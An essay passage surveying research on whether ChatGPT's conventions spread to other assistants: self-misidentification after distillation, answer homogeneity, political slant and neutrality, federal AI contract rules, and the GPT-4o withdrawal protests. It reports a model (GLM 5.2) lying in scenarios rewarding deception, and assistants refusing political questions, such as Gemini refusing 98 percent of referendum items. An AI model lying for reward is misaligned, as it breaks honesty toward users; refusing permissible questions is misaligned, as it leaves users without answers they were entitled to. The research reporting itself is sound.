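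GLM 5.2, from the company Zhipu, always identified itself correctly without a prompt, but its behavior changed when a prompt gave it the name Claude. On six topics that the Chinese government restricts, its share of uncensored answers rose from 17 to 85 percent. In scenarios that promised a reward for lying, it lied 22 percent of the time, down from more than 60 percent. But little of this was specific to Claude. GLM also became less censored when the prompt named another Western company as its developer, and any assistant identity, including its own, reduced its rate of lying to between 20 and 40 percent.

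GLM's writing style under the name Claude was partly a caricature. In these scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced 88 percent of its honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you". GLM's use of such phrases rose from 12 to 42 percent. But it also wrote "I appreciate" in 61 percent of its answers, compared with 1 percent for Sonnet. Berczi and Kim think GLM had learned a stereotype of how Claude talks.

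Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten replies on 17 July without any prompting, yet explicitly telling it to be Claude barely changed how it wrote or behaved. It almost never lied, with or without the instruction, but GPT-5.2 almost never did either, so this doesn't make Kimi especially similar to Claude. By 20 July the false claims had vanished, apparently because Moonshot had made a correction on its servers, so the mistake was far from locked in.

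Such corrections also mean that the number of models that still call themselves ChatGPT may understate how many learned from its text. Berczi and Kim suspect that developers specifically train their models not to say "I am ChatGPT" because the error is so well known. They cite an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. It found that when Kimi K3's hidden reasoning mentioned a company the model should not claim as its maker, that company was OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic.

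Distillation probably does not carry conventions such as refusals very well. Anthropic states that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models that other companies distill from it. The company has an interest in saying so, because this makes unauthorized copies look more dangerous, but the claim is plausible. The distillation campaigns it describes mainly collected reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and this material contains few examples of a model declining a request or talking about itself.

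### Have assistants become alike?

ChatGPT's influence might be broader than a name or a phrase. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models now give strikingly similar answers even when a question has no correct one. They had each of 25 models respond 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", taken from a collection of real conversations.

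To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which averaged 0.81, shared whole phrases in a product description for iPhone cases. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the metaphors about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

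The paper compares these scores with those for answers to different requests, which are mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. This comparison makes 0.8 look more unusual than it is, because two people who each write a metaphor about time will also score above that range just by sharing a topic. The paper's current version describes the comparison only as a reference for the scale.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer baseline. From the answers of 43 of the original models, they picked pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They sorted the ideas in two ways, by having a language model read the answers and by grouping the embeddings.

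| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs in the original study, regardless of idea | 81% | 61.2% |

Even among the pairs with different ideas, 20 to 32 percent passed the threshold of 0.8. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested. The bottom row also compares answers from the same model, which should be more alike than answers from different models. The averages between models are more relevant to whether assistants resemble one another, and the lowest of these are close to the median for pairs with different ideas, which was 0.70 to 0.72.

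The reanalysis also showed that the metaphors about time consisted of one dominant image and many rare ones, not two groups. Rivers appeared in 90.2 percent of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, and weaving in only 3.3 percent. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. The answers varied more when they reworded the request, for instance by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, so the common answers are partly defaults that a user can change.

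Neither study establishes whether models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. They leave open whether the hivemind is real. Even if it is, it would be weak evidence of ChatGPT's influence, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity and every model learns from their writing. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and text generated by other models as possible causes but do not claim to know which is responsible.

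One-word answers are easier to compare than paragraphs because nobody has to decide how similar two of them are. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one thing in each of 96 categories, such as a tree, and repeated every request eight times. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of replies. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. Successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen moved closer to the common answers, while Claude's fifth generation moved away from them.

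Yet the same questions can also be used to tell the models apart. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then identified an unknown model by calculating which of the 94 was most likely to have given its replies. With forty one-word answers, this method picked the exact model 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent by guessing. Models give the same answers to most questions, but when one differs from the rest, it tends to do so consistently. For example, a model that answers "petrichor" when asked for a smell, where most others answer "lavender", will usually give that answer again.

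Parikh also gave 14 of the models a new persona with the system prompt "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." By asking 31 questions four times each, he could still identify the models 91 percent of the time. A new name evidently leaves most of a model's small habits unchanged.

### Companies that wanted to be different

The essay in Asimov's Addendum argues that the leading AI companies deliberately made their assistants different from one another to gain a competitive advantage. OpenAI came first and set the template of a careful, accommodating assistant that avoids giving offense. Anthropic put more emphasis on values and trained Claude on a written constitution. Elon Musk's xAI presented Grok as the rebel among assistants, including in its politics. The essay calls this divergence schismogenesis, a term the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used in the 1930s for the way groups in repeated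 contact can become less and less alike. Schismogenesis usually happens slowly and without anyone choosing it, unlike the divergence the essay describes in AI.

This describes Grok better than Claude. Anthropic's researchers wrote down their criteria for an assistant in 2021, when there was no ChatGPT to differ from. The essay also says Claude took AI further toward caution, which doesn't fit all the evidence: Claude Sonnet 3.5 used fewer stock refusals than GPT-4o, and Anthropic's models rarely include medical disclaimers. The essay relies on impressions of the products and doesn't measure their differences. It also acknowledges that companies copy what works, and says Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools feel closely related.

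A first mover can influence even competitors that deliberately differ from it, which is a form of path dependence. Grok's rebellious character makes sense only because the public had already learned from ChatGPT to expect a well-behaved assistant. Had OpenAI released something rude and funny in 2022, a later competitor might have advertised its good manners.

The part of the persona that spread most widely is its general outline, a polite, helpful program that presents itself as an AI. Berczi and Kim found signs of this shared character in personality questionnaires. Kimi K3 was indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on seven of eight traits, and GLM 5.2 was nearly as close. But ChatGPT influenced this outline less than any other part of the persona, since the outline is older and most companies would want it in a product for the general public. The assistants diverged in the details each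 company added, including tone, favorite phrases and willingness to provoke.

The clearest example of ChatGPT's influence on other assistants is that some of them called themselves ChatGPT. The name entered other companies' models through their training text, without anyone's approval, and developers have been removing it ever since. The phrase "As an AI language model" could have spread the same way, but its origin is harder to trace because any developer who wants an honest assistant has a reason to make it say that it is an AI.

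## Political neutrality: shared slant, drift and government rules

Early ChatGPT also relied on its standard self-description when a conversation turned to politics. It told users that it was a language model and so had no opinions. Such a statement is only one of three kinds of neutrality, and an assistant can have any of them without the others:

- An assistant professes neutrality if it tells users that it has no political views.
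- It declines to take sides if it withholds its own verdict on a disputed question, whether by refusing to answer or by setting out several positions.
- It has no measurable slant if its answers, taken together, do not favor one side when researchers score them.

A developer can teach a model to call itself neutral with a few example replies. A slant is harder to remove, because it may come from many small, unintended choices of emphasis. Later assistants could therefore have learned ChatGPT's way of talking about politics without its slant, or the reverse.

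### ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 ChatGPT told users it was impartial, as Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues reported in *More human than human* (2023). Two years later it still denied having any political views, according to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025).

ChatGPT was less consistent about declining to take sides. Soon after its release, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (*The political ideology of conversational AI*, 2023) gave it the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that matches voters with parties. It could answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". It agreed with most of the statements and tended to add a long, unrequested justification.

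A year later OpenAI's newer model was more guarded. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 assistants eleven political tests and prompted them to pick one of the listed answers. GPT-4 gave no usable answer 33 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Instant 31 percent, mostly because they refused to choose and claimed to have no political preferences. The average across all the assistants was 11 percent, and one version of Google's Gemini stayed below 1 percent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants therefore shared a habit of declining to take political positions, but the habit was not yet standard across the industry.

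ChatGPT's answers leaned left, whatever it told users about itself. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting guide, it matched the Greens 72.4 percent and the nationalists 38.2 percent, although the Greens had won only 14.8 percent of the vote in 2021. It also came closest to the Greens on a Dutch voting guide. Its answers to the Political Compass, a test of 62 statements, put it among left-libertarians, who favor economic equality and personal freedom. Hartmann and colleagues report 630 statements in total, but only 130 were distinct. The rest repeated these with changes in order, wording or language, and the lean persisted in all of them.

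Motoki and colleagues had ChatGPT respond to the Political Compass statements as itself, then as an average Democrat and as an average Republican, and repeated the exercise 100 times in random order. The answers it gave as itself resembled those it gave as a Democrat. In versions for Brazil and the United Kingdom, they resembled those it gave as a Lula supporter and as a Labour supporter. This method compares ChatGPT's answers with its own portrayal of partisans, so a caricature of Republicans would also have made it look more like a Democrat.

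The Political Compass test has no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) lists three studies of ChatGPT from January and February 2023, all of which forced the model to choose an answer. A slant that appears under these conditions may be real, but a user who asked an ordinary question and got a summary of both sides might never have noticed it.

*Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) compared where ChatGPT placed itself on a left-right scale with its answers to 16 questions on subjects such as inequality and the size of government. Its answers were further left than where it had placed itself, especially on the environment, civil rights and inequality.

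### Drift to the right

ChatGPT's slant may have changed within weeks of the first measurements. *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* tested the version of 1 March 2023 and compared it with Rozado's earlier results, most of which came from the version of 9 January. The score moved from about 30 percent left-wing to 2.8 percent right-wing on one test, and from 75 to 16.9 percent left-wing on another. OpenAI was working to reduce bias at the time, which might explain the change. But the January version was no longer available, so the researchers could not repeat the earlier tests under the same conditions.

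If the lean did nearly disappear, it later returned. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) found that both models consistently gave left-libertarian answers on the Political Compass, despite OpenAI's stated aim of neutrality.

"Turning right?", by Yifei Liu and two colleagues, then followed successive versions of the same two models. The researchers collected 3,000 responses to the Political Compass from each model, using three accounts in case the model treated users differently (Hedrih, 2025, *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*). Euronews (2025) reports that both models moved significantly to the right over time but remained on the libertarian left. Liu and colleagues could not link the movement directly to changes in training data and acknowledged that they had not isolated every other possible cause.

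*Changing Tunes*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covered more companies and used more realistic questions. The researchers wrote 200 questions on 12 political topics, based on real changes in regulation, and asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to answer them every week for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral and hedged more as time went on, so the habit of not taking sides grew stronger at all three companies. The models' answers also drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version.

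It is less certain that the whole industry is drifting in one direction. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared twelve pairs of older and newer models and found that six newer models had moved in each direction. But with so few pairs, the test had only about a 39 percent chance of detecting a drift even if three quarters of models were moving the same way.

Over shorter periods, an assistant's politics are fairly stable. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked models' scores from day to day before the US midterm elections of November 2026. After 25 days, the scores that Gemini and the Claude models gave to presidential actions differed from their earlier scores by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. On any single day, they differed more from other models' scores, by 0.67 to 0.88 points, except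 that two settings of Claude Opus were closer to each other. Most of the variation over time appeared within one day, so it was largely random rather than steady drift.

Mistral's model was an exception. The average difference from its own earlier scores rose from 0.67 to about 1.0 point, mostly because of a single change to its system in the middle of the month. A model's slant is not locked in if one update can change it. Companies often make such changes without telling users, and Aksoy, Weber and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* that a measurement of bias may be out of date a day later.

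### How far assistants agree now

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) uses role-play to get past assistants' tendency to avoid taking sides. Each of its 20 scenarios puts the model in a political conflict, such as one over a halfway house in its neighborhood, and presses it over four stages to take a position. Three judge models rate the replies on ten traits, five typical of liberals and five of conservatives. The ratings combine into a score from −100 (furthest right) to +100 (furthest left).

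Seven of the eight models scored between 25 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, scored on the right, but the paper gives three different scores for it: −22.7, −17.84 and −7.81. Only −7.81 fits the reported variation between scenarios, which was so large that the score is not statistically different from zero (*p* = 0.27).

But when Khetan and Khetan had the judges rate a deliberately balanced text, it scored +15.5, so zero is not the center of the scale. Measured from +15.5, the seven models are only 9 to 23 points to the left, and Grok is 23 points to the right, which is too far to be a likely result of chance. The judges were also not independent, because the Claude and Grok versions that served as judges were among the models tested.

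Models with similar scores did not always support the same policies. GPT supported a $25 minimum wage, while Claude and Grok opposed it. DeepSeek had the second most left-wing score but opposed a carbon tax. All eight would have let speakers with extreme views give a talk, and none clearly supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools.

The kind of question matters as much as the choice of model. Barmettler gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss parliamentary candidates complete before elections, and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members. The models, including Grok, clustered tightly to the left of the parliament's center. The main models from different families agreed with one another more closely (92.3 percent on average) than politicians from the same party did (88.6 percent).

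Barmettler then gave nine leading models short official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini refused 98 percent of the time, which left eight to compare. On the questionnaire, these eight had generally agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. On the referendums, most were closest to the center parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it would vote.

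One explanation is that left-wing parties recommend change more often. A model that becomes cautious about specific proposals will then vote with the center, whatever principles it endorsed in the questionnaire. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at about the same rate, so its votes show opposition to change more than a right-wing slant. The referendums also allowed only two answers, while the questionnaire allowed four. This difference explains some of the lower agreement with the left but not the shift toward the center.

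Many voters ask an assistant to write something for them. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) studied this use before the Swedish election of September 2026, in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and opinion pieces, and gave the prompts to six models. Another model then classified each text as supporting the proposal, opposing it or neutral. For prompts that did not call the proposal good or bad, the table counts the proposals on which at least half of a model's texts fell into one category.

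| Model | Mostly neutral texts | Mostly supportive texts | No clear tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 7 | 23 |
| Gemini | 43 | 27 | 37 |
| Claude | 31 | 21 | 55 |
| Mistral | 22 | 31 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 38 | 58 |
| Grok | 9 | 50 | 48 |

No model mostly opposed or mostly refused any proposal, and refusals made up 0.9 percent of all the texts. The prompts probably explain some of the lack of opposition, since a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro already invites a supportive one. When a prompt did specify a side, all six models took it in 83 to 99 percent of cases on average. Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking the sorting of the texts against human judgments.

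These results count against the idea that other companies inherited ChatGPT's reluctance to take sides. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's model was neutral on far more proposals than any of the others, and Mistral, DeepSeek and Grok wrote in support of proposals more often than they stayed neutral. Gemini, which had almost never declined to choose in Rozado's tests, refused nearly all of Barmettler's short referendum questions but readily wrote about Swedish politics. How an assistant handles politics now depends heavily on the company and the task.

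Grok also took different positions from the other models. It supported making Swedish health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five were close to neutral on average. It opposed a third legal gender, which the others supported, and was more favorable to life sentences for teenagers than they were. But its texts were about equally close to the positions of the center-left Social Democrats and the center-right Moderates, so it was not consistently conservative. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar mixture in ordinary political conversations, where Grok was conservative on security and national strength but liberal on social justice. Averaging such positions into one score can make Grok look like a centrist.

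Grok nevertheless claims to be neutral. Khetan and Khetan quote xAI's published instructions, which allow it to ignore a user's attempt to force a partisan answer and instead pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint." Claiming neutrality is the part of early ChatGPT's political behavior that spread furthest, since even xAI, which advertised Grok as a political alternative, adopted it.

### Where a shared slant comes from

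Other assistants could have developed the same political slant as ChatGPT independently. Hartmann and colleagues suggested three possible sources of ChatGPT's slant: the web pages it was trained on, the people who wrote and ranked its answers, and the filters OpenAI used to block harmful content. Other developers trained their models on similar web pages, hired people to do similar work and blocked similar content.

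GPT-2 provides evidence that web text influences models' political lean. OpenAI released it in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and had not trained it on human feedback. Barmettler notes that it was one of the first models in which researchers found a left-wing lean. Neither ChatGPT nor the raters who later worked on it can have caused that lean.

Human feedback seems to have added to the slant. *Personality testing of large language models* summarizes research by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, who compared models' opinions with those of different groups of Americans. The models leaned toward the liberal views of wealthier and better-educated people, and the models trained on human feedback did so most. OpenAI's contractors had instructions to favor no political group, but a rater can prefer an answer that sounds reasonable without noticing that it also sounds liberal.

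Barmettler considers this kind of training the leading explanation and cites work in which base models began near the center and moved left as developers trained them to follow instructions. The five base models Rozado tested showed no clear lean either, but 42 percent of their answers were unusable. In a sample of the answers, Rozado and the program that sorted them agreed on the meaning only 56 percent of the time. Rozado rightly calls this part of the results inconclusive.

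Barmettler also argues that the cause can't be the training text, because Chinese and Western models gave similar answers to the same German questions. This doesn't follow, because developers in both countries probably collected many of the same German web pages, so their models may have learned about German-speaking politics from the same writers. Khetan and Khetan's results are weak evidence that the training text is the cause. A Qwen model that they describe as a base model scored 25.7 and its assistant version scored 26.1, but the supposed base model played its roles as readily as the others did, which true base models rarely manage.

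ChatGPT's answers could still have spread the slant. Rozado found that a modest amount of politically slanted text was enough to move a model to a chosen point on the political spectrum, so a model trained on ChatGPT's replies might have picked up some of their slant. But a left-leaning answer doesn't identify its source the way a model calling itself by the wrong name does, and the shared causes would be enough to produce the same slant. Because this retraining is easy, a developer could also give its model a different slant, as xAI's results with Grok suggest.

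Companies that sell to the whole public have customers in every party, so they share a reason to profess neutrality. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* cites research in which Americans preferred the more neutral answers but perceived a left-wing slant in many models. Apple had a similar reason to make Siri deflect political questions in 2018. ChatGPT made professing neutrality familiar, but competitors would probably have done it anyway.

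### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

In 2025 a very large customer began to demand neutrality in writing. On 23 July President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum of 11 December also known as M-26-04, sets out how agencies must apply it. Contracts have to require two things:

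- Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

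The second principle concerns what developers intend. A developer who secretly instructed a model to favor a party would violate it, but a model that leans left because of its training text would not clearly do so.

Every vendor has to provide an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report answers that break the principles, and documents that summarize the model's training, risks and test results. If the planned use calls for it, an agency can ask for more, such as details of the system prompt, the content that filters block, the results of bias tests, any training done outside the United States, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If a vendor breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract.

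The exemptions are broad. The rules do not apply to national security systems, although the budget office encourages agencies to follow them there where practicable. They also don't cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork. Agencies need not impose the requirements on models obtained under a free, open-source license, but should still check those models. Agencies have to add the requirements to existing contracts only where practicable. The memorandum expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the director of the budget office decides otherwise.

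The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, turns these principles into a contract clause. The assistant's answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The contractor must test for bias, where feasible with pairs of matching prompts about opposing sides. For example, a tester might ask for one speech supporting a tax cut and another opposing it, then check whether the assistant puts equal effort into both. The contractor must correct any systematic bias at its own expense and retest every year. If it fails to, the department can withhold payment, stop using parts of the system or terminate the contract. For now, the clause does not apply to the management and operating contracts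 under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories.

This clause goes further than the executive order because it requires that the system not "systematically favor or disfavor" any viewpoint by default, so even an unintended slant could put a contractor in breach. Whether a contractor is found in breach may then depend on the test. Barmettler's models would have looked left-wing on a questionnaire and centrist on a set of referendums, and the department's clause refers to test suites that the government defines. The memorandum also does not rank the two principles, which can conflict. If one party's position contradicts the evidence, a truthful answer will disadvantage that viewpoint.

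In one respect, the government has reinforced an existing convention. The Energy Department's contracts now require much the same neutrality that OpenAI had asked of its raters. A company that wanted to sell an openly partisan assistant would have to give up federal customers or build them a separate version.

But the order also changes who decides what neutrality means. OpenAI wrote its own guidelines and could revise them when users complained. Under the order, federal officials judge whether a model is neutral, and the president who gave them that power named the order after the politics he wanted to keep out. The order's standard is worded like the one companies had already adopted, but it was chosen politically, and another administration could use the same procedure to look for a different kind of bias.

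There is little evidence so far that the order has changed the assistants the public uses. The rightward movement reported in "Turning right?" came before the order, since Euronews covered that study in February 2025. *Changing Tunes* found further movement but did not establish a cause. Companies may also be able to satisfy agencies without retraining their models, because the memorandum lists customizable system instructions among the controls a vendor can offer. The contract terms could nevertheless outlast the policy behind them. Unlike the memorandum, the Energy Department's letter has no expiry date and remains in force until the department replaces or cancels it.

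## Users: early habits and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

ChatGPT's conventions could have spread through its users only if people formed lasting expectations with it and took them along to other assistants.

### How soon people settle on a way of asking

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, looked for users' habits in 139,535 sessions from 7,955 people. The sessions come from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. The people reached the models through a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and had agreed to be recorded. Zhu and colleagues studied only the first message in each session, because later messages depend on the model's replies.

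An opening message mixes what someone wants with how they ask for it. The researchers used a version of the data that separates these two parts from each other and from any background text or role the model is told to play. In "Please, can you write a cover letter for a bakery job?", the task is to write the letter and the wording is "Please, can you". With the tasks set aside, the researchers could compare how people ask for computer code with how they ask for song lyrics.

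Zhu and colleagues turned each part into an embedding and measured the distance between two texts as 1 minus their similarity. A wording counted as a new type if it was more than 0.125 away from the types the person had already used. Among 2,032 long-term users, the average number of types after *i* sessions closely followed these curves:

types of task ≈ 0.645*i* + 0.898

types of wording ≈ 1.004 ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

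That works out to about four types of task and two types of wording after five sessions, and about fourteen types of task but only three or four types of wording after twenty. People kept finding new uses for the model but phrased their requests in the same few ways.

People also tended to reuse their early wording. For each of thirteen common words and phrases, the researchers compared people who had used it in their first five sessions with people who had not. In all thirteen cases, those who had used it early were more likely to use it later, by a factor of 5.7 to 49.4. The table gives some examples and includes the letter *b*, which has no meaning of its own, for comparison.

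| Word or letter | Later use, if used in first five sessions | Later use, if not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hi" | 21% | 0.4% | 49.4 |
| "please" | 29% | 2.5% | 11.5 |
| "can you" | 23% | 2.0% | 11.5 |
| "I" | 23% | 4.0% | 5.7 |
| the letter *b* | 9.7% | 4.3% | 2.2 |

Some of this is personality, since a polite person will write "please" in the first session and in the fiftieth. Zhu and colleagues tried to remove such differences with a regression that gives each user their own baseline, and early use still multiplied the odds of a later "please" by 79. But whether someone wrote "please" in the first five sessions is also a fixed fact about that person, so the regression cannot distinguish a polite character from a habit that formed by chance. The ratios are good evidence that people are consistent, but much weaker evidence that their first sessions made them so.

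Habits also differed between users. The distance between different users' wordings stayed at about 0.156 regardless of how many sessions they had completed, while one person's successive wordings were only 0.08 to 0.11 apart. Unlike touch typists, WildChat users shared no habit that other companies would have to accommodate.

### What happened when the model changed

These habits loosened when people tried a new model. WildChat offered only GPT-3.5 at first, then made GPT-4 fully available in October 2023 with the same interface. 246 people had more than three sessions with each model. Their last few opening messages to GPT-3.5 used nearly identical wording, but their first few to GPT-4 were typically at a distance of 0.1 to 0.2 from those messages, about as much as a newcomer's first attempts differ from one another (*p* = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶).

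This result deserves as much weight as the recurring words. Users with settled habits changed how they asked when the model changed, even though it came from the same company and the page looked the same. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini also changes company and interface, and may have even less reason to keep old habits.

However, this method compares old wording with new, so a person who switched directly from one fixed phrase to another would look like someone exploring. People also chose when to try GPT-4 and may have saved it for a different kind of work. Zhu and colleagues found that wording varies with the task, most of all in requests for emotional support.

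The researchers acknowledge that neither result establishes a cause. Every conversation was with an OpenAI model. ChatGPT had been public for four months when recording began, so a user's first session in WildChat was not necessarily their first with an AI assistant.

The logs' biggest limitation as evidence for the claim about ChatGPT is that they record how people ask but include no ratings of the answers. A person may always write "can you" and have no opinion on whether an assistant should refuse, hedge or call itself a language model. The withdrawal of GPT-4o is better evidence of what users demand, because it took away behavior they liked.

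### OpenAI removes GPT-4o and brings it back

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Only the original model had been the default for as long, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no deprecation period, in which an old model stays available while its users prepare. As soon as an account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, and conversations begun with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5.

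Protests began within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth "that felt... human". On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that subscribers to the 20-dollar Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o, and that the company would watch usage to decide how long to offer it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that by 12 August the model was back in the menu by default for all paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

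Users made one of the largest AI companies restore a persona in less than a week. They had some leverage because many of them were paying customers, and people with free accounts did not get the model back. OpenAI (2026) later attributed the decision to feedback from some Plus and Pro subscribers, who wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

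*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Few posts mentioned moving to a competitor. Users can easily get a recipe or a piece of code from another company's assistant, but not the particular character they are attached to.

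The protest was also partly about having no choice. Among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 51.6 percent also made demands about users' rights, compared with 14.9 percent of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. The higher figure comes from only 31 posts, but it suggests that not every protester was defending GPT-4o's manner. Some might have objected just as much to suddenly losing any tool they paid for.

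Such posts also can't represent ChatGPT's users in general. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Attachment also varied by language. In a sample of 150 posts, *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found emotional attachment or dependency in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones.

### The second removal

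OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users asked for it back, but those who selected it could still receive another model's answers. In late September 2025, OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. It was in such conversations that GPT-4o's persona mattered most to these users.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and the company gave fifteen days. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular purpose.

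OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This probably understates its popularity among people who could choose it. In December 2026, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. If the ratio of subscribers to users was similar in January and OpenAI's figure included all users, 0.1 percent of users would be about 1.2 percent of subscribers. Even so, nearly all subscribers were using something else on any given day.

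Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, posted by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement, but OpenAI gave way only in August, so the number of complaints doesn't explain the different outcomes. By February, OpenAI had given some warning, could point to low usage, and had newer models that it considered adequate replacements.

Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28.2 percent said that nothing equivalent existed, and 36.7 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship. Only 2.3 percent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service. Wu sorted the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, and more than a fifth of the posts fitted none of the main themes.

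Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets outside software send requests to its models, but that access is ending too. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026), a Chinese report from October on the continuing campaign to save the model, gave 23 October as the shutdown date for the earliest version. OpenAI has since given three months' notice that it will shut down the remaining text versions on 14 January 2027. Some supporters now ask the company to publish the model's weights, so that others could run it and keep the persona without OpenAI's help or permission.

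### What the protesters saved

The protesters kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months and may have had a longer effect on its successors. OpenAI said their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company worked on the models' personality and let users choose a style such as "Friendly" or adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release, so users who grew attached to it had less time with it than GPT-4o's users had with theirs.

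Unlike the typewriter makers who adopted QWERTY, OpenAI kept one feature of the old persona only as an option. Users who were attached to that persona can have some of what they liked without it becoming standard for everyone else. If other companies also make tone adjustable, established users will have less influence over the default.

GPT-4o's history also counts against the idea that the public was especially attached to the first assistant. The best-known campaign to preserve an assistant's behavior defended GPT-4o, which came out almost eighteen months after ChatGPT. Its supporters valued it for feeling human, and it had moved away from the original ChatGPT's convention of constantly reminding users that it was a language model.

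For some people, though, GPT-4o was the first assistant they knew well. Anyone who joined ChatGPT during the 451 days when GPT-4o was the default met it before any other OpenAI model. Personal first impressions may matter a great deal, but each new group of users can form them with whichever assistant is current, so they give OpenAI's choices from 2022 no extra influence.

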